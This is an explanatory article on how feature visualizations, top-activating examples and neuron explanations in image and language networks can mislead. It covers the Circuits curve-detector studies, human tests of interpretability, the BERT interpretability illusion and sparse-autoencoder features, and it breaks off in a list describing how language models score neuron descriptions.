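# How feature visualizations and neuron explanations can mislead, and how to check them

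## How researchers work out what a neuron responds to

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose how the steps are arranged, but the numbers used in them, called weights, come from training, which adjusts the weights little by little over many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what the intermediate steps should compute, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what they do compute. One of its oldest methods is to pick a single component of a network and ask what kind of input makes it respond. Researchers usually answer with a handful of real inputs or with an image synthesized for the purpose, and they disagree about how far to trust either.

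### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron, or unit, takes in numbers from the previous stage of the network, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons at the same stage make up a layer, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next.

Many image networks run the same small calculation at every position of the picture, so one detector yields a grid of activations, which researchers call a channel. They usually treat the channel as one neuron and reduce the grid to a single number, such as its average. Most of the examples below come from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its layers have names such as mixed4a and, deeper in the network, mixed4e.

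A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, if three neurons have activations 3, 0 and 1, and a direction gives them weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the activation along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is a direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Researchers need the broader term because a network may spread a feature (a property of the input that it detects) across several neurons.

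An ordinary program does what it does because somebody wrote the code for it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that no one can explain a generative AI system this way, and he traces many worries about deception and misuse to that opacity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that testing a model's outputs can confirm that it has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If neurons detect recognisable things, researchers can begin to work out how the model calculates its outputs. In Amodei's example, a neuron that detects cars draws on wheel detectors that are active below the body of the car.

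The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes work on artificial neurons as the same search for the stimulus a neuron responds to most strongly.

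### Ranking real images

The plainest method is to show the network a lot of images and see which ones come out on top. A researcher takes a dataset, preferably one that played no part in training, runs every image through the network and records the neuron's activation each time. Sorting by that number puts the top-activating examples first. The researcher then looks at these, often only the top nine, for something they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search as

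$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

where $I$ is the set of images, $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for image $x$, and $v$ is the direction under study. The angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add sum worked out above, and "arg max" means the $x$ that makes the sum largest.

Every image in such a ranking is a real input, and the researcher can also look further down the list at images that activate the neuron only moderately. But a photograph can contain several things that might activate the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the images needed to find out, and the top nine images may show just one of several kinds of thing that activate the neuron.

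### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization, which its inventors called activation maximization in 2009, drops the dataset and builds the image from scratch. The goal fits in one line:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

Here $x$ is any image, meaning any setting of the pixel values. $f(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives $x$, and $x^*$ is the image that produces the highest activation. The only difference from the ranking is that the search covers every possible image instead of a fixed collection.

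Nobody can try every possible picture, so the search climbs instead:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel a small step in whichever way raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

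Each round replaces $x$ with $x + \eta \, \partial f / \partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that gradient ascent on the image can stop at a local maximum, so in practice $x^*$ activates the neuron very strongly but isn't guaranteed to activate it the most.

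The standard reference for feature visualization by optimization is *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. Its main argument for the method is that optimization separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Branches may appear in most photographs of birds, but an image optimized to activate a bird neuron should contain them only if branch-like pixels themselves raise the activation.

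### Noise, and what it takes to remove it

The procedure above mostly fails when followed exactly. Nguyen and colleagues show the image it produces for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The image is fine-grained static that strongly activates the neuron, and the classifier labels it a bell pepper, though no person would see a pepper in it.

A colour image of the size this classifier accepts, 227 pixels square, consists of 154,587 numbers, and gradient ascent can change each one independently. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, but much of the gradient, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, points towards rapid variation from one pixel to the next. The resulting static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still change a network's answer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully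 understand where the patterns come from. They suspect in particular the steps at which a network shrinks its grid of positions, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

The remedy is regularization, which means adding a constraint that keeps the image closer to something natural. The simplest form is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ and maximize $f(x) - R(x)$. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses static, but it also discourages sharp edges, which the neuron may detect. Another option is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. A third approach searches only among images that a second network, trained to imitate photographs, can generate.

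For most of their own pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran the search for 2,560 steps, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and rescaling it by up to 5 percent. They also described the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scaled the waves so that the search no longer favoured fine detail. This last change affects the path of the search but not the formula it maximizes. They could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also led it to different maxima.

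These choices range from weak to strong constraints on the image, and each has a drawback. Weak constraints show what drives the neuron without the influence of things that merely occur together in photographs, but the resulting image may be unlike any the network receives in use. Strong constraints give realistic pictures but bring back misleading correlations. For example, a generator that has only ever produced birds on branches will add the branch. The strongest constraint allows only actual photographs, which makes the method equivalent to ranking a dataset. With a learned generator, a viewer also may not know which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

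Newer methods occupy different points on this same spectrum. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the method from the 2017 article, and *SALVE* (2025) also combines penalties and random transformations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that the older methods tend to fill the picture with repeated fragments when applied to larger modern networks. Their alternative matches the statistics of real images that the neuron responds to, rather than maximizing the activation. The old problem then returns, because most of the real images that activate a neuron for part of an animal's face may also contain grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore need a second technique to estimate which parts of the scene matter to the neuron.

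### The dog's head that was mostly fur

Even a clean image can be misread. In the 2017 article, the image synthesized for unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows eyes and edges that all curve downwards. Anyone who saw only this image might conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once and added a diversity term, a penalty that grows as the images become more alike. Some of the new images had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards. All of them had the texture of fur, so they revised their interpretation and checked it against the top-activating photographs, which broadly supported it. One photograph showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

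The first picture did activate the neuron, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it showed everything the neuron responds to. The photographs could have misled viewers in the same way, because fur of that kind in ImageNet is mostly on dogs. It took the eyeless images to suggest that the neuron responds to fur, and an example as odd as a spoon to make that interpretation convincing. Even so, the check consisted of looking at pictures, and the article gives no count of how often fur without a dog activates the neuron.

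"Feature Visualization," the article that did most to popularize the method, warns that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet of what a neuron responds to. Its fix is to generate several images and push them to differ, but that pressure can add details unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. The article concludes that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding."

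### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Fur is a single kind of thing, and arguably so is a ball, though unit 9 in layer mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball that look quite different from each other. But when the diversity term is switched on, the synthesized images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and also cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to this neuron and listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as what it responds to. They rejected the idea that it detects some subtle quality shared by cats and cars, because the images contain clearly distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

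Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues now apply a stricter test, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to each of those things. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own combination of neurons, and one neuron can be part of many combinations. This works as long as the features that share neurons, such as dogs and cars, seldom appear together.

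If a neuron can respond to a mix of unrelated things, perhaps some other direction in the layer, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, responds to something more coherent. Szegedy and colleagues ranked images along random directions in a network for handwritten digits and in one for photographs. The top images seemed to share a theme just as much as those for single neurons did, so they doubted that single neurons are special. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than neurons do, and conceded that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones. If the top-activating examples for an arbitrary combination of neurons can share a theme, a shared theme is weak evidence that the network uses that particular combination.

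The sparse autoencoder is a later attempt to find better directions. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their largest autoencoder had 131,072 directions. Researchers still have to work out what each direction responds to, and they largely use the methods described above.

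### From pictures to descriptions

After looking at the images, a researcher usually writes a neuron explanation, which is a short description of what a neuron or direction responds to, such as "dog fur". Language models now often write these explanations. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, which means that, by GPT-4's own scoring, they account for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most.

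*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and an image generator to explain neurons in image networks. The language model proposes a concept, the image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model is then given the scores and proposes another concept, and this repeats ten times. For one neuron, the first concept was "pool table" and the final one was "weightlifting", whose pictures activated the neuron more strongly. This shows that pictures of weightlifting activate the neuron, but not what else does. The other high-scoring concepts give some hints, but they include only concepts that the language model proposed.

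## The Circuits thread's case for trusting neuron explanations

The Circuits thread, a series of articles in Distill that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, is the most sustained attempt to establish what a neuron does and doesn't respond to. Its contributors spent months on a handful of neurons in one network, InceptionV1, and tested each explanation in several ways that don't all share the same weaknesses.

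### Claims that could turn out to be false

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the paper had only anecdotal evidence for this.

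The first claim is the one that matters for neuron explanations. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, the Circuits researchers were persuaded that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They didn't think every neuron was, or that the explanation was always easy to guess. One family of neurons puzzled them until they realized that these neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They regarded polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the link between them stands for 25 possible connections.

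They wanted to hold such claims to the standard of natural science, where evidence must be able to refute a claim. Anyone who understands a circuit, they argued, should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Later that year, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also called for falsifiable hypotheses, but as a criticism of the field. They used single-neuron methods as one of two case studies of research that leans on intuition and risks illusory progress. Both camps accept the standard but disagree about whether work on neurons meets it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a middle position, concluding that causal and mechanistic research does better by this standard but that its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

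### Seven arguments about curves

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, but many doubt that single neurons detect ears or faces. Curves fall between these cases. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors, and each addresses a different possible mistake.

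1. Images optimized to activate the neurons consistently show curves. This makes it unlikely that curves merely accompany the real cause.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate the neurons strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate them moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted ones. If the synthesized image had little to do with real inputs, or if a second kind of input also activated the neurons, it would probably show up here.
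3. Drawings of curves activate a neuron only near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly. This counts against rival labels such as "line" or "corner", and against objects such as clocks that happen to contain curves.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next angle takes over. Neurons that responded to different objects, and not to one shape at different angles, wouldn't hand over like this.
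5. The weights leading into the neurons spell out a method for detecting curves. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer contribute positive weights, laid out along the curve, while those for the opposite orientation contribute negative ones. A second cause of activation that no test image happened to contain should leave a trace in the weights. The researchers saw none, although many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.
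6. Later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. It is therefore unlikely that the network uses the curve detectors for some unrelated purpose.
7. The researchers set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. An account that only sounded right would probably have failed.

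These arguments do not rule out a second kind of input that is rare or activates the neurons only weakly, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. The circuit arguments also depend on the labels of neighbouring neurons. A weight from an "early curve detector" is evidence only if that earlier neuron does detect curves, and the researchers established this with much the same tools. The problem is small for curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels, so the researchers could trace every connection back to the input. Olah and colleagues expected to rely more on circuits in the deeper layers, because it is harder to draw test images for neurons such as dog-head detectors. But the chain of connections from the pixels to those neurons is much longer, so more of the labels along it could be wrong.

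### Unit 3b:379

The thread's follow-up study of curve detectors covers ten neurons but concentrates on unit 379 in mixed3b, or 3b:379. It separates several things that "this neuron detects curves" might mean. Causality means that the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that usually comes with them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curves, across a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function.

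The team considered drawings the best evidence for generality. Some simple drawn curves raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and neither colour nor filling in the shape mattered much. An angle activated the neuron mainly when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded off the corner. But barely visible changes to a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the team described the neurons as fragile.

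To test purity, they sampled photographs from the whole range of activations, not only the top. One team member sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels correlated well with the activations, and strong activations reliably indicated curves.

The weak activations looked more troubling. The neuron had a positive activation in only about 11 percent of cases, and most of those were very weak. Strong activations were so rare that they were invisible on a plot of how often each level occurred. The neuron also responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. A skeptic could fairly object that "curve detector" described only a small part of what the neuron did.

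The team's reply was that counting cases gives weak activations too much weight, because a weak activation adds little to the next layer. They instead multiplied each activation level $a$ by its frequency $p(a)$. These products add up to the neuron's average activation, or expected value:

$$E[a] = \sum_a a \, p(a)$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1,000 images and 500 on 30 images. There are more than 30 times as many weak activations as strong ones, but the weak ones add up to 10,000 and the strong ones to 15,000. For neuron 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55 percent of the total activation.

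That is a majority, though not a large one. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire, with some justification. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller was seeing afterimages and found subtle curves hard to judge. When the team visualized what the previous layer had contributed to the activation, faint curves appeared in many of the photographs labelled as unrelated. But much of that contribution comes from simpler curve detectors, so the visualization was likely to contain curves anyway. A second person labelling the same photographs would have been a better check.

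The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but took months. They still maintained that anyone can grasp the basics of a neuron family within seconds, because a synthesized image shows what causes the activation and dataset examples show what the neuron responds to in practice. Most neuron explanations rely on this quick version of the method, which is also the version other researchers have tested.

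### Whether people learn the cause from the picture

Olah and colleagues make a causal argument for feature visualization: "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more". This is slightly too strong, since regularization and any diversity term also shape the image. An optimized image proves that one particular arrangement of pixels produces a high activation, but it doesn't show which parts of the arrangement matter or whether photographs activate the neuron for the same reason. A person has to infer both from the image, and an experiment can measure how well people do this.

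Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on neurons inside a network, using InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With synthesized reference images, the ten participants were right 82 percent of the time, so the images helped. With real photographs, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92 percent of the time and gave their correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72 percent with synthesized images and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that researchers had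 picked as especially clear gave only slightly better results than random ones.

One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that the point of explaining a neuron is to know how it behaves on natural inputs, which seems right. But their task didn't isolate what made a neuron respond, so a participant could match one dog photograph to another without knowing whether the neuron responded to the eyes or the fur.

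Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed that question directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies of each, one with a 90-pixel square covering the spot where it lowered the activation most, and the other with the square where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

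With synthesized images as references, people were right 68 percent of the time. They scored 66 to 67 percent with dataset examples, blurred photographs or a mixture, and 60 percent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given 63 percent. The participants were mostly crowdworkers, 50 in each condition, but two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The square patches can't always have covered exactly the part of the image that mattered, which may have lowered every score. Even so, the experiment was designed to detect the causal advantage claimed for synthesized images over photographs and did not find one.

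This weakens the idea that a synthesized image and some top-activating examples are strong evidence by themselves, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the drawings, the weights or the handwritten circuit.

### Newer networks, and a flaw in the test

The thread's confidence about typical neurons came mostly from studying InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of experiment on 767 neurons from nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with InceptionV1's 6.8 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and photographs were more helpful than synthesized images in every network.

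They also made the task harder for two of the networks by having participants judge photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very high, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and nearly to chance with synthesized ones. The reference images had shown what the neuron responded to at its peak but little about the range just below. The study of 3b:379 deliberately sampled that range, which a quick look at the top nine images misses.

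Later results mostly agree. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares the test photographs to the reference images by visual similarity. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual neurons. Across 835 networks and more than 70 million neurons, networks that classified images better tended to have less interpretable neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) partly conflicts with this finding. Among convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1, the smaller and less accurate ones usually scored lower on interpretability.

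The newest human study casts doubt on the test itself. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the forced-choice test for two of the 2023 networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should have dropped to 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on one network and 53.6 percent on the other, apparently because the least activating images were still on screen and let them rule out the wrong answer. Earlier scores are therefore too high, by different amounts for different networks, and correcting them reversed the order of the two networks' scores.

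This probably doesn't undo the finding that photographs beat synthesized images. Borowski and colleagues also tried showing a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, so that participants couldn't answer by elimination, and photographs still did better, by about 73 to 65 percent. But the 82 and 92 percent figures probably overstate how well people understood the neurons.

Colin and colleagues then tested directions from sparse autoencoders with a different task, in which people either clicked on where they thought the feature was in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, did worse than a network of the same size trained only to classify. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model, but located them least accurately, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

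### The signal of structure

A defender of the thread could reply that none of these percentages measures understanding. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue more generally that a single number leaves out most of what is going on, and that researchers in a young field don't yet know which numbers to trust. Researchers can measure something carefully without establishing that it tracks the property they care about. On Olah and Jermyn's own team, summary statistics made a change to autoencoder training look promising until somebody inspected the resulting features.

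The forced-choice test illustrates their point well, since its scores partly measured skill at eliminating wrong options. But it took another controlled experiment to find that flaw, and examining neurons more closely would not have revealed it.

Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure instead of statistical significance. If an observation contains a pattern far too intricate to be chance, and the pattern can't have come from the measurement or any other source, it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need error bars to show that he had seen cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. Cherry-picking doesn't invalidate this kind of evidence, because one undeniable picture of a cell is enough to show that cells exist. Their example from neural networks is the pattern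 of weights between curve detectors.

The Circuits thread's own warning about saliency maps shows why the condition about other sources matters. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input image that supposedly mattered to the network. Some methods produce crisp maps whose detail comes mostly from the input image, so the detail alone is not evidence about the network. The same caution applies to the pictures used to explain neurons. A top-activating photograph is full of structure because it is a photograph, and a synthesized image may owe some of its structure to regularization or to a learned image generator. The weights are better evidence here because they are part of the network and no input image contributes to them.

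### A real structure with the wrong label

Olah and Jermyn write of the curve weights, "We could argue over interpretation, but there's clearly something there." They concede that the interpretation is debatable, and a neuron explanation is an interpretation. It can be wrong even when the neuron detects something real, as with the unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads but turned out to respond to fur.

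The curve study has a similar case. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like it detects upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. Dataset examples suggest that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, and the team admitted that choosing between the two descriptions was a judgement call.

Support for a label has to come from tests that the label could fail. If neuron 3b:379 detects curves, it should respond more strongly as a corner becomes rounder, and weights written to detect curves should reproduce its behaviour. Both predictions held. The curve label is therefore much better supported than most neuron explanations, including nearly all of those based on two sets of pictures.

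Later work has changed the account of what the feature is, even for curve detectors. The curve family had gaps at some orientations, and some neurons responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the drawn-curve test on directions from a sparse autoencoder and found detectors for several of the missing angles. One of the double-curve neurons split mainly into two single-curve features, along with a double-curve feature that shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer directions at once.

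Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Nick Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, go further in *Structuring Sparsity*. They trained a variant of the autoencoder that represents a feature as a small group of directions instead of one. A single group stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the group gave the angle. They conclude that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous curve feature. However, their method assumes that features can take this form, which makes it more likely to find one that does. If they are right, "detects curves at this angle" still predicts well when each neuron activates, but the network has one curve feature instead of the family of ten that the original study counted.

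## The BERT illusion and how neuron explanations are tested now

Neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, seems to detect different things depending on the text used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 questions from the website Quora by how strongly they activated this neuron. The top questions included ones about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect questions about songs. But when the team ranked Wikipedia sentences the same way, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a record contract in 2010. In the top sentences from novels, someone took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

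Any one of these lists would have supported a confident explanation of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion because the explanation looks clear and consistent until someone checks more evidence. Looking further down the Quora ranking, as the Circuits researchers did with photographs, might not have exposed the illusion, because Quora questions rarely read like history articles or scenes from novels.

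### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common the illusion was, the team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four datasets, one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia text and one of novels. BERT computes 768 activations for every word or piece of a word. The team kept only the activations for a special marker at the start of each sentence, which are commonly used as a summary of the whole sentence.

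Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, each set from a single dataset. Some sets contained the ten sentences with the highest activations for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction, and others contained ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

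| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns less often in random sentences than in the sentences that most activated a neuron, so they weren't simply imagining them. But they found patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons, so the doubt that Szegedy and colleagues raised about single neurons in image networks applies to BERT too.

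Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. This average is based on few neurons. The paper's figure of 25 is the sum of the counts for the separate datasets, so it apparently counts some neurons more than once.

### Why the pattern changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each dataset covers only a small part of English. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a neuron's top-activating sentences are the points farthest out in that neuron's direction. The four datasets occupy such different regions of this space that a simple classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The top-activating sentences from one dataset can therefore be unrelated to those from another.

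We can't always find a neuron's real meaning by trusting the dataset that activates it most strongly and assuming the others lack suitable sentences. In 38 percent of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so neither dataset was clearly the better guide.

The second cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so a sentence far out in some direction often has similar sentences beside it. The team compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of them to its nearest neighbours. The two kinds of distance matched more than twice as closely for sets with a pattern as for sets without one. A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1 percent of Quora sentences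 filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

The last cause is that annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. The most cautious found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and the most generous found 1.6.

### Directions that keep their meaning

The same paper gives evidence that some directions do have a stable meaning. It distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region occupied by one dataset. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

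To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each dataset by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each. They called a neuron-word pair monotonic if the count only rose or only fell from the first group to the last. Within a single dataset, between 22.7 and 29.6 percent of pairs were monotonic. Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two are monotonic, so chance alone would give 1.7 percent.

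Of the pairs, 1.9 percent were monotonic in all four datasets. The chance rate of 1.7 percent is for a single dataset. If the four datasets were independent, about one pair in 13 million would be monotonic in all of them by chance. They aren't fully independent, since they're all in English, but the gap is far too wide for chance to explain.

However, not all of these pairs fit a global concept. The count rose in every dataset for 0.8 percent of pairs and fell in every dataset for another 0.8 percent, so for the rest it apparently rose in some datasets and fell in others. The words most often involved were also very ordinary, such as "can", "is" and "are", along with the quotation mark. BERT seems to have some global directions, but this is weak evidence that it has any as specific as "questions about songs".

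The study covers one model, one summary per sentence and a few dozen directions, nearly all in the final layer. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested that the illusion occurs there too. This is too little evidence to conclude that neurons in general have no stable meaning. The interpretation of the curve detectors is also supported by evidence from drawings and weights, which was missing for neuron 221.

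### Better units and a stricter standard

Bricken and colleagues, who continued the Circuits work, accepted part of the criticism. They observe that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning if you look only at the top examples. In response, they replaced neurons with directions from a sparse autoencoder and required descriptions to make sense on a diverse dataset, which may include synthetic or unusual inputs made up to test them. They relate this standard to the curve study's criteria of causality, generality and purity.

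Their clearest example is a direction for Arabic script. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program can recognise Arabic tokens by their character codes. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of those on which the direction fires (has an activation above zero). The share is 25 percent where the direction barely fires and 98 percent where its activation is above 5. The direction does not fire on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix for "the", which activates a different direction. When the researchers set the Arabic script direction's activation to zero, the network got worse at predicting Arabic text.

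Bricken and colleagues picked this direction because it is easy to test, but it isn't typical, since few concepts have their own alphabet. For more typical cases, one member of the team scored the interpretability of 162 directions and neurons blind. The median score was 12 for the directions and 0 for the neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis.

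### The Golden Gate Bridge at typical activations

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They named one direction the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

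A critic objected to the name in a blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. By Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activates the direction is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimated from a graph that the name fits less than 10 percent of the activations. If such directions were used as alarms, one labelled "code error" would go off on many things that aren't errors, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

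One commenter replied that researchers should weight each activation by its size, and the Circuits team defended neuron 3b:379 in the same way. Templeton and colleagues likewise argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They add that setting very weak activations to zero can make a direction more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case that large activations matter in their one-layer model, but they concede that there is no watertight argument for larger models. The commenter also acknowledged that later parts of the network may use the weak activations.

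The critic is right about the name, though. Even if weak activations hardly affect the model's output, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a poor description of what the direction fires on. A more accurate label would give the range of activations for which the name holds. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had a related problem when they repeated Anthropic's analysis on Llama 3.1, an open model. They found it hard to tell apart directions with similar themes.

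### Predicting activations from the description

An autoencoder can have millions of directions, far too many for people to check, so language models grade the descriptions as well as writing them. The usual test goes as follows:

1. A language model reads texts that strongly activate the direction and writes a description.
2. The researchers set aside other texts, half of which activate the direction.
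3. A language model that sees only the description guesses which of these texts activate it.
4. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gets 0.5.

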